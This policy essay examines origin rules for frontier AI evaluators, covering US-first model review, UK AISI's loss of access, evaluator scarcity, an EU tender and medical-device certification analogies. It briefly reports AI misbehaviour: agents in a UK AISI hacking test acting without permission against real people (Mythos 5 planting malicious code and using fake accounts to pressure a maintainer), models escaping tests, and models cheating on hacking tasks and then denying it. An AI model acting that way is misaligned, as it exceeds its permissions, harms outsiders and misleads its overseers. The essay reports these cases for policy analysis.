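The June order is well documented in Anthropic's public statement and the Commerce Department's letters. The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is also fairly certain, because de Zoete acknowledged it. The September request probably happened, although the sources are unnamed officials. An American official explained it to Politico, and a British one confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The reversal has the weakest support. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's story, according to The Straits Times.

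Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Butcher attributes the decision to the White House, but Anthropic has not explained it publicly, and it launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The American official said that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. US testers may have already finished with GPT-6 Astra, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested.

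UK AISI's later work fits the reported reversal. On 1 December it published tests of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the model's safeguards against hacking were disabled for the tests. Ordinary customers cannot use such a version, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access. It is unclear whether the institute had that access before the model's release in November.

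### The security case for domestic testers

The official's stated reason was that the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a serious argument when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because whoever has the model first can repair those flaws or exploit them. Each additional organisation with access makes it more likely that a spy or thief will obtain the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, before the repairs are complete. Even a trustworthy ally adds to this risk, because a hostile state may break into the ally's computers.

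The case for restricting access is weaker for Britain than for most countries. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so delaying access leaves British defenders less time to prepare. An evaluator that tests remotely and never holds the weights also poses less risk of theft, and the developers may be easier to steal from. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, keeping British testers out does little to protect the weights.

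The best evidence for caution is an incident at UK AISI itself. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had run a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

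Models also escaped from tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ran in the United States. The common factor was a capable model with inadequate containment, so a rule about containment would address the danger more directly than a rule about nationality. A White House official could reasonably cite this incident as a reason not to give powerful models to a foreign laboratory, but it also produced one of the most important findings about Mythos 5. If the June order had stayed in force through July, UK AISI would have avoided Mythos 5's attack but missed this finding, and agents running on other models could still have acted without permission.

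Classified knowledge is a stronger reason for using domestic testers, at least for some tests. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon or attack a particular military network may depend on secrets that only cleared staff can see. An evaluator without those secrets may not recognise a dangerous answer. Under Executive Order 14409 the benchmarks for hacking ability are also classified, so a British team could not simply rerun them. But Britain has its own secrets and cleared experts, and UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. British testers could therefore draw on knowledge that American testers lack.

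The need for secrecy is a reason to reserve some tests for cleared Americans, but not to bar everyone else from the model. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centres would provide an expert second opinion without foreign access, so the need for a second assessor does not by itself justify choosing a foreign one.

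The order in which governments see a model also doesn't affect access to models outside the review process. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), officials decided in August to apply the US review only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Foreign evaluators can test an open model as soon as its developer publishes the weights.

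### What UK AISI and CAISI found in the same models

UK AISI and CAISI have tested several of the same models but have published few results that can be compared directly. In late 2024, both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute). The model did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American hacking tests and slightly better on the British ones. Neither result was wrong, since the institutes used different tasks, but either one alone would have made the ranking seem more certain than it was.

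In September 2025 OpenAI described what the two institutes had found in its products. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. UK AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. With only one of the institutes testing, OpenAI would probably have learned of the other's findings later or not at all. But the findings differed because the teams chose to examine different things, and two American teams with different specialities might have done as well.

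Fable 5 is a less encouraging case. Testers from both governments took part in thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards and agreed they had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers then reported a narrower bypass. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow bypasses would exist, so the official testers were not wrong. But the report that worried the government came from a private company, which suggests that the number and variety of testers may matter more than having two governments among them.

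In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They measured, among other things, how often it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their collaboration shows that security concerns need not prevent joint work, at least on a model that neither government controls. It is poor evidence of what either institute would have missed alone, because they published a single assessment.

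UK AISI has also published its own findings. It tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Most would not admit it when asked. In 29.2% of later simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). Mythos 5 had done much the same for real in July.

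American testers may have seen the same behaviour, but because the US government's hacking benchmarks are classified, foreign governments and the public might never find out. Excluding UK AISI could therefore reduce what outsiders know about a model even if the US government missed nothing.

Two testers with separate access can also estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the American team finds 12 flaws in a model and the British team finds 10, with 6 in common. The British team has found half of the flaws the American team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws and that the total is about 20. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. The American team alone would have missed 8 and would have had no way to estimate that number. The calculation, which ecologists also use to count animals, assumes that a flaw found by one team is no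 more or less likely to be found by the other. If both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, the true total is higher than the estimate. Neither government has published the lists of flaws needed for this calculation.

### Delay and loss of access

The effect of a US-first rule depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Once Claude Opus 5.5 was on general sale, UK AISI could use it as any customer could, though with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.1. UK AISI apparently had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, from its launch to the reported reversal. According to The Next Web, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, when Mythos 5.1 was already in use.

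UK AISI's own pause in testing accounts for part of the September gap. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October. Even with early access to Mythos 5.1, it could not have run its most dangerous tests on the model in September, though it could have run others, as it did on GPT-6 Astra. The exclusion therefore probably caused fewer missed findings than the headlines suggested, but a longer one would have caused more.

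A short delay can leave foreign evaluators no time to test a model before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch. If the American and British governments start testing at the same time, each has 45 days. If the Americans take the first 30, the British have 15, and the developer has less time to fix whatever they find. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, the British have no time. Testing in sequence can help if the developer waits and the Americans share their results, because the second team can check the repairs and look for other problems. Supervised remote or on-site access might let both teams start at the same time without distributing the model more widely.

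Missing a whole generation of models would be more serious, because models' hacking ability is growing fast. In April 2026 a preview of Mythos became the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a newer, harder simulated network in all 12 attempts, although the network's designers had left no deliberate way in. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences. An institute without the newest models would give such warnings late and struggle to tell whether its own tests were still hard enough.

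Commentators disagree about how Britain should respond to its dependence on American goodwill. According to The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said it would be "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on UK AISI for more than another two years. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent safety testing compulsory. Britain could require testing before a model is sold there, but a developer might then launch elsewhere first, and a British law could not override an American export order. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the loss of access a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, an American-only rule would exclude the evaluator with more capacity.

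## How an origin rule shrinks the pool of AI evaluators

Few organisations can test a frontier model for serious dangers, and most of them are in the United States or Britain. If a licence or public contract allowed only domestic evaluators, American regulators could still use most of these organisations, but European regulators could use almost none. The table lists some of the better-known evaluators. "Autonomy" means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human help.

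| Evaluator | Kind | Country | Main speciality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government | Britain | Hacking, safeguards, autonomy |
| CAISI | Government | United States | Hacking and other national security risks |
| METR | Non-profit | United States | Autonomy |
| Apollo Research | Specialist evaluator | Britain | Deception |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | United States | Biology |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit | United States | Attacks on safeguards |
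| Transluce | Non-profit | United States | Tools for examining model behaviour |
| Irregular | Company | Israel and United States | Hacking |
| Booz Allen | Defence and technology contractor | United States | Testing AI systems for clients |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Non-profit | Britain | Research and evaluation for UK AISI |
| SaferAI | Non-profit | France | Risk modelling and governance |

SaferAI is the only organisation in the table that is in the EU. The table leaves out Chinese organisations, university groups and the government institutes of countries such as Japan, Canada and Australia, so it understates the world's total. But other signs also suggest that Europe has few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues come from 27 organisations, and SaferAI and the Berlin think tank interface are among the few in the EU. When the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to Brussels to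 discuss evaluation criteria, the two featured speakers in the cybersecurity session were Irregular's chief executive and someone from the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to Irregular.

Few evaluators publish reliable staff numbers. UK AISI, which has reported more than 100 technical staff, is unusually large. The specialist non-profits have tens of people each, and only some of them can lead a test for a given danger.

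Evaluators can't easily replace one another. SecureBio (2026), for example, offers a ready-made Virology Capabilities Test, writes new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and compares models' scores with those of human experts. A team that specialises in testing models for deception could run the ready-made test, but without biologists it would struggle to write new ones or to judge whether a model's free-form answer would help someone grow a virus.

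### How scarce evaluators are

Several governments hire the same few evaluators. SecureBio's work for the AI Office is its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. SaferAI also works for the AI Office, and in October 2025 the British government hired it to review UK AISI's methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the contract notice from the ministry that runs UK AISI, cites "absence of competition for technical reasons" as the reason for not inviting competing bids. This is one of the standard legal grounds for a direct award, and the contract was worth only about £64,000, so the notice doesn't prove that nobody else could have done the work. Still, the British government hired a reviewer based in Paris even though it has one of the strongest groups of evaluators in the world.

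A larger British contract, however, attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). In July 2025 the ministry chose a partner to help UK AISI evaluate models' hacking ability and autonomy, for up to £5 million. Many organisations evidently think they can do this work, though the number of bids doesn't show how many were good. The ministry gave quality 70% of the marks and price only 20%, so it presumably had some choice among competent bidders. Evaluators may therefore be scarcer in biology, or in work that needs deep access to a model, than in evaluation generally.

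A regulator that wants a model tested before release and without its safeguards has far fewer teams to call on than the field's published output suggests, because most evaluators get only ordinary users' access. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, or about 11 a month.

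Demand for evaluators is rising. Besides California's two new laws, the state's governor has asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. Nearly 30 countries have backed a call for independent evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). If each of those countries required domestic evaluators, most would have to build a pool of them from almost nothing.

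Regulators and AI developers compete for the same specialists. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that EU member states were short of money and losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Zenner was discussing enforcement of the AI Act, but a domestic evaluator would have to recruit from the same labour market.

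The supply of evaluators can grow. Britain has planned a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement, to run from April 2026 to March 2030, according to a notice on the government's Find a Tender site. Automation should also let each team do more, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible. Automation helps less with work that needs rare specialists, such as deciding which biological threats to test for.

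### A model of the pool with invented numbers

Suppose the world has 20 evaluation teams, 4 of which can test for biological risk, and a country's origin rule admits 5 of the 20. Assume for now that nationality is unrelated to speciality, so the 5 are in effect a random draw. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose 5 teams from the 20, and C(16,5) = 4,368 ways to choose all 5 from the 16 that cannot test for biological risk. The chance that none of the admitted teams can test for biological risk is therefore 4,368/15,504, or about 28%.

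If the rule admits 10 teams, the chance that it excludes all four falls to C(16,10)/C(20,10), about 4%. Doubling the number of eligible teams cuts the risk to less than a sixth of what it was, because each extra team could be one of the four.

If only one eligible team specializes in biology, the regulator can't get a second opinion or replace that team when it is busy. With 5 eligible teams, the chance of having exactly one biology team is about 47%. Including the chance of having none, the country would have at most one biology team about three times in four.

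A country also needs to test for dangers outside biology, and it could have five excellent evaluators and still be unable to test for one it cares about. Suppose that of 20 teams, four specialise in biology, four in hacking, four in autonomy, four in deception, and four in none of these. Five teams picked at random would cover all four dangers only about 17% of the time, compared with 83% for ten teams.

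Real teams are clustered in certain places. Suppose 12 of the 20 invented teams are in the United States, 5 in Britain, 2 in the EU and 1 elsewhere, and that of the four teams able to test for biological risk, three are American and one is British. An American-only rule then leaves 12 teams, including three biology teams, and a British-only rule leaves 5, including one biology team. An EU-only rule leaves 2 teams and no biology team. By contrast, 2 teams drawn at random from all 20 would include at least one biology team more than a third of the time.

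An origin rule with the same wording therefore does little damage in the United States but a great deal in Europe. An American legislator might reasonably accept the small loss to guard against spying, but a European legislator who copied the rule would be taking a much bigger risk. Even in the United States, the rule would exclude the British biology team, and the remaining evaluators would miss anything that only that team would have noticed.

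The model oversimplifies by treating teams as either competent or not and by holding their number fixed. A team may learn a related speciality within a year, and guaranteed work may encourage new domestic teams to form, which is the usual argument for protecting domestic industry. The model's estimates are therefore a better guide to a rule's first few years than to its long-run effect.

### When conflict-of-interest rules apply too

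Suppose a conflict-of-interest rule disqualifies half of the 20 teams, again at random. Ten remain, and the chance that none is a biology team is a tolerable 4%. An origin rule that admits half of the teams has the same effect by itself. If a country adopts both rules, about 5 teams remain and the chance rises to 28%. Officials who consider each rule separately could easily underestimate their combined effect.

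The assumption that half the teams have conflicts may be plausible, because the field is small and many of its members know one another. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing safety groups as too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

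Contracts with developers create a different kind of conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on both of the state's new laws, told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted to being careful because "we want them to let us back in". Disqualifying everyone with a developer's contract would remove that pressure, but it would also exclude most of the people who have ever had deep access to a frontier model.

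Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Former employees of AI companies are among the most likely recruits for a new evaluator, since they know how to get a model to perform at its best and where its safeguards tend to fail. A two-year cooling-off period would delay their hiring, and their knowledge would become outdated in the meantime.

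These conflicts probably cluster around San Francisco, where many of the developers are. If so, strict independence rules would shrink the American pool most, and an origin rule would then bar some of the foreign evaluators with the fewest ties to American developers. The two rules might conflict less in Europe, because a local evaluator is less likely to employ a developer's former staff or have a director married to one, though it is also less likely to have the experience that former staff bring.

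A government could instead use evaluators from outside the safety groups. Curi mentions Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect problems such as how often a model writes insecure software. Large contractors like Booz Allen can satisfy almost any American rule on ownership or citizenship. They have less of a public record of testing frontier models for deception or biological risk, so a regulator would gain independence from the safety groups and developers but be less sure of the evaluators' competence.

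### The AI Office's safety tender

In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to help it assess general-purpose models. The €9.08 million contracts are a useful test of an EU-only rule because they show whom the office chose when it could hire at least some foreign organisations. The work includes risk-modelling workshops, red-teaming, and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the contractors must also build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission.

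The office divided the tender into six lots. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists their values: €2 million for hacking, €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and for "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination, and €1.08 million for software to test AI agents. The EU's Digital Europe Programme funded the tender, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

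The best available account of the eligibility terms is an AI-generated summary of the tender documents, which is weak evidence. SamuelK, who worked for a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, passed it on. According to the summary, a bidder from outside the EU could qualify depending on its country, and the country restriction did not apply to subcontractors, who only had to pass checks for sanctions and past misconduct. The tender's result fits this summary, at least for CBRN risks.

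FAR.AI leads the winning CBRN consortium, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). The other full members are SecureBio, for biological threats, and SaferAI, for governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights, for CBRN threats, and Equistamp, for building evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

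SaferAI is the only one of the six with a clear base in the EU. GovAI is British, and the other four appear to be American. An EU-only rule that also covered subcontractors would have removed the consortium's leader and both of its specialists in CBRN threats. It would have left only SaferAI, which is good at modelling risks but had relied on its partners for expertise in biology.

The rule would have made much less difference to the sociotechnical work. Technopolis Group, a research and consulting group with several European offices, won that contract. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Only the Oxford academics would clearly have failed an EU-only rule. Europe has many researchers who study discrimination and other social effects of technology, but few teams that test whether an AI model could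 help someone make a pathogen.

These two lots account for €3 million, about a third of the tender, and the announcements don't name the lead contractors for the other four. The other bidders for the CBRN lot are also unknown. The loss from an EU-only rule is the difference in quality between the winner and the best eligible European bidder, which could be small if a strong European team came second. There is some reason to doubt that one did, because SamuelK complained that lucrative AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork thoroughly but had little AI expertise.

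The effect would also depend on how the rule treated subcontractors. If the EU had restricted only the lead bidder, SaferAI could have led the same consortium, with FAR.AI and SecureBio as its subcontractors. The Commission would have kept the American biologists and had a European company to hold responsible. But that arrangement might strain a small organisation. SamuelK advised bidders with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner and thought only those with more than 50 could comfortably apply alone.

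An EU-only contract of this size could hardly have paid for a new European biology team. The €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year for three years, shared by six organisations. That can pay for some of existing experts' time, but training virologists to test AI models, and keeping them when developers offer higher salaries, would take more money over a longer period.

### What a local office can and cannot provide

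At least some AI evaluators could satisfy an establishment rule by opening a local subsidiary. Rethink Priorities UK, which won the £5 million British contract, is the British arm of an American non-profit. Governments also open foreign offices, as Britain did when it announced a San Francisco office for its institute in 2024 to recruit local experts and be closer to the developers.

Tools are the easiest to move, because an evaluator can copy its software and test questions to another office at almost no cost. Part of SecureBio's job for the AI Office, for example, is to fit its existing tests into the Commission's framework. Classified material and tests that one government has paid to keep private are exceptions. Each additional office with a copy of a secret test also makes a leak more likely, and the test is much less useful once its questions get into a model's training data.

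A rule about where staff must be based can do far more harm than a rule about where the company is registered, even though opening a local office seems to satisfy both. Each expert can be in only one country at a time. For example, if an evaluator has six people who can lead biological tests and a thorough test needs three of them, it can run two tests at a time from one office. If the United States, the EU and Australia each require two of these leaders to live locally, the evaluator can staff all three offices, but none of them can run a thorough test alone. The problem largely disappears if colleagues abroad may help remotely.

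The evaluator could hire locally instead. Europe has plenty of virologists and security researchers, but few have experience drawing out abilities that a model does not show at first. New recruits would learn fastest beside the experienced staff, who are in the other office. An established group can probably train them within a year or two, faster than a new European organisation could, but new models are released more quickly than that.

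An evaluator's new subsidiary may need the developer's consent before it can test anything, because the developer's contract is with a particular legal entity and often limits access to named people. A developer that worries about theft has reason to refuse access at a second site. The AI Office's contractors can get access more easily because the AI Act lets the Commission demand it for the experts it appoints. A European subsidiary could not rely on that power for voluntary tests before release.

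A subsidiary also remains subject to the laws of more than one country. If an American evaluator filled a Paris office with French staff to satisfy the EU, another US government order like the one in June 2026 would cut those staff off from the models it covered.

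## Notified bodies when assessors were scarce or foreign ones cut off

The supply of assessors has shrunk in European product certification, which has not yet happened in AI evaluation. Stricter EU rules for medical devices pushed out many testing firms without changing where such firms could come from. Brexit and a breakdown in talks with Switzerland then cut off British and Swiss firms because of their location. The comparison with AI works well for queues, costs and the time it takes to approve an assessor, but less well for skill, because a notified body mostly checks a product against written requirements, while an evaluator of frontier models often has to look for dangers that nobody has described yet.

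### How a notified body gets and keeps its status

Article 28 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires every EU member state to have at least one notifying authority, the public body that examines, designates and monitors notified bodies. These authorities may not sell assessments or consultancy. The officials who examine an applicant may not decide on its application. A state may leave examination and monitoring to its sole national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority.

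A testing firm in Munich that wants to certify AI for biometric identification applies in Germany, where officials or the accreditation body check its procedures and its staff's qualifications. If the firm passes, the notifying authority reports it to the Commission and the other 26 governments through an electronic tool. Under the AI Act, the report must list the types of AI system the firm may assess and include proof of its competence (Springlex, *Article 30 Notification procedure*, 2024). The Commission and the other governments then have two weeks to object if the firm has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other documents. If nobody objects, the firm can start work, and the Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list (European Commission, *Article 35*).

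The firm's assessors first examine the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. They then examine the AI system's technical documentation. Under Annex VII of the Act, they can also access the training data and run their own tests. If they still cannot tell whether the system complies, they can ask to inspect the trained model. A notified body therefore has stronger formal rights of access than most evaluators of frontier models.

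The developer chooses, contracts with and pays the notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised this arrangement because the assessor has a commercial relationship with the company it assesses. Jacobs and the other contributors work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but are also part of it. EU law has some safeguards. For instance, the Medical Device Regulation forbids notified bodies from tying their assessors' pay to the results of assessments.

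A certificate issued in Munich is valid in Lisbon because it confirms compliance with EU law, which is the same in both places. Portugal can't demand a second certificate, although it can restrict a product that turns out to be dangerous. Portugal relies on the German authority to monitor the Munich firm and to suspend or withdraw its designation if the firm falls short. The Commission can also investigate. This need for supervision is the main legal reason for the establishment rule, since a European authority normally has no power to inspect a firm in Toronto.

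Certificates are accepted across the EU, so weak supervision in one country can let bad certificates into the others. Supervision also differs between countries. Cyprus has put one commissioner in charge of notification and market surveillance for AI, while Finland has spread the work over several existing agencies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Germany planned to use the authorities that already oversee notified bodies for medical devices, machinery and other products, according to *Notification*, published by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator. Assessors of AI in radio equipment might therefore answer to different officials than assessors of AI in medical devices.

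### The medical-device bottleneck

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which followed a scandal over faulty breast implants, took effect on 26 May 2021. It set stricter requirements for manufacturers, especially on clinical evidence, and for notified bodies. Designations under the older laws did not carry over, so each body had to apply again, and teams of national and Commission experts inspected it.

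Around 80 bodies could certify medical devices in the early 2010s, and fewer than 60 could by 2018. When the new regulation took effect, only about 20 had passed the new inspection. Some of the missing bodies were British or Swiss, but most were not. The establishment rule was essentially the same in the old and new laws, so the shortage came mainly from the higher standard, the slow inspections and some firms leaving the business.

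Numbers have recovered since. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission, regularly surveys every notified body. The first column of figures below includes bodies for laboratory diagnostics such as blood tests, which come under a related regulation. The other two columns are running totals for medical devices only.

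| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference between applications and certificates in the last row, almost 15,000, doesn't show how many products are still waiting. The applications include some that the bodies refused or the manufacturers withdrew, and 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate. One application can also lead to several certificates, and only a little over half of all certificates were first-time ones. Some bodies also changed how they count during the period. The table does show that the system was badly behind in 2023 and has since caught up a good deal.

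In February 2026, 62% of the notified bodies that had issued certificates for quality management systems typically took 13 to 18 months to issue a new one after the contract was signed. When the certificate also covered the product itself, which the riskiest devices need, 51% of bodies took 13 to 18 months, 31% took 19 to 24 months and 10% took longer. Manufacturers first had to get a contract, which took less than two months in 65% of cases, but more than 1,300 applications waited over six months.

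Manufacturers caused part of the delay through incomplete submissions and a rush of applications, neither of which more assessors would have prevented. Only 14 of the 52 medical-device bodies found more than half of the submissions they received complete. Manufacturers had to apply by 26 May 2024 to qualify for extra time, and applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the biggest jump between any two surveys.

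By 2026 notified bodies had refused 989 applications, about 3% of the total, and had cited insufficient resources only 30 times. They more often cited an incomplete application or a product outside the body's designation. These figures leave out manufacturers who asked informally, heard that the body was full and never applied, so they probably understate the staff shortage, particularly in the early years.

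The number of bodies is also a poor guide to capacity. Of the 52 designated for medical devices in February 2026, 13 had never issued the more demanding kind of certificate, which covers a product as well as the quality system. Some were newly designated, and others may specialise in simpler devices. An AI regulator could easily overestimate capacity if it counted licences without checking what the licensed firms had done.

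### What the shortage did to quality

The EU responded mainly by postponing the deadline for replacing old certificates. Certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023 the EU extended this to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer had applied in time and the device posed no unacceptable risk. The extension kept useful products on sale. It also let some implants stay on the market for more than six years after the stricter regulation took effect, based on an assessment under rules the EU had decided were too weak.

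In this way, scarcity can lower the quality of assessment even if every assessor does careful work. The better test exists, but there aren't enough people to run it, so products go on relying on the older one. The same could happen in AI if a government required licensed evaluators, found too few of them and let developers keep assessing themselves in the meantime.

RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of medical-device companies in the EU had reduced their product range. This could be good or bad for patients, because a company might drop a device that it knew would fail, or a sound one that sold too few units to justify the fee.

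The surveys don't measure safety, because they count applications, refusals, certificates and months, but not injuries, recalls or faulty devices that a body passed. Refusal counts can't be used to measure safety either. In laboratory diagnostics, where the number of notified bodies grew from 10 in 2023 to 19, one body reported 127 of the 145 refusals. That body may be unusually strict, receive unusually bad applications or count refusals differently.

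Scarcity could make assessors stricter, because a notified body with a full order book can do without a difficult client, and the client has few other places to go. But a manufacturer that has waited 18 months will press hard for approval, which could make assessors more lenient. The medical-device figures are consistent with either effect.

### Why this is not evidence about origin

The new regulation raised the standard for assessors, required more evidence from manufacturers and brought more products, including much medical software, under outside assessment. Demand for assessments therefore rose just as the supply of assessors fell. At least some of the firms that dropped out presumably could not have met the new standard. An origin rule, by contrast, would reduce supply without changing the standard, so the firms it removed might be as good as those that remained, or better.

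The arithmetic of a queue carries over to AI evaluation. Suppose 50 assessors each complete 10 assessments a month, 6,000 products are waiting and 450 new ones arrive every month. The wait is 12 months, and the queue shrinks by 50 a month. If an origin rule then removes a fifth of the assessors, the remaining 40 complete only 400 assessments a month. The wait rises to 15 months at once, and the queue grows by 50 a month instead of shrinking. After two years, 7,200 products are waiting and a new arrival can expect to wait 18 months.

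The effect is large only because the assessors in this example were already close to their limit. If they could have handled 1,000 products a month, losing 10 of them would hardly have mattered. The harm from an origin rule in AI will therefore depend on how busy evaluators are when the rule takes effect.

As supply recovered, the number of medical notified bodies grew by 14 between March 2023 and February 2026, or about five a year. That industry had decades of experience, an established method and manufacturers who had to pay. A country building up domestic AI evaluators from almost nothing should probably not expect to add them any faster, though they may need less time if their government inspects them less thoroughly.

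### Britain's own mark, and its retreat

British notified bodies could certify products for the whole EU until the end of 2020, when Brexit took full effect and they lost that status. The large groups had expected this for more than four years. BSI, the British standards and certification group, had already moved its European medical device certificates to a subsidiary in the Netherlands, and SGS moved its own from Britain to Belgium. In a position paper on AI rules, BSI (2026) describes itself as both an EU notified body and a UK approved body.

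For firms like these, the EU's origin rule mostly changed which legal entity signed the certificate. They had to hire or move some staff and go through a new designation, but much of each group's expertise remained available to European manufacturers. Having time, money and clients worth keeping helped them do this. Some other British firms left the European market.

Britain responded with its own origin rule. It turned its former notified bodies into "approved bodies" and created the UKCA mark, which was to replace the EU's CE mark in Great Britain. Products that had needed an outside assessor under EU law would still need one and follow the same procedures, but the assessor would have to be British. A boiler maker selling in both markets would have needed two certificates for the same boiler, based on nearly identical requirements and perhaps issued by two branches of the same assessment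 company.

Northern Ireland still follows EU product rules. According to the British accreditation service and the business ministry (UKAS (2021)), a manufacturer there could use a UK-based body for a product that needed outside assessment under those rules. But the product then had to carry a "UKNI" mark beside the CE mark, and the manufacturer couldn't sell it in the EU. The same assessment against the same rules was therefore valid in Belfast but not in Dublin, regardless of how well the assessor had done the work.

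The British rule never fully came into force for most goods. Conformance's *UKCA information* lists the delays. Britain originally planned to stop recognising the CE mark at the end of 2021, but in August 2021 the government moved the date to the end of 2022. On 14 November 2022 it announced a further two-year delay, and on 1 August 2023 it said it would keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely.

The government had also weakened the rule in June 2022, when it announced that manufacturers could use tests and certificates from non-UK bodies, done for the CE mark, as the basis for a UKCA mark, according to LRQA's *UKCA UK Conformity Assessment*. For a time, a product could carry the British mark without any new British assessment. The change of August 2023 was so abrupt that the government's guidance, *UKCA marking* (2023), still said that day that new product types would need British approved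 bodies after 2024. By October, the revised guidance said that goods meeting EU requirements would be accepted, including those that EU bodies had assessed. That became law in 2024.

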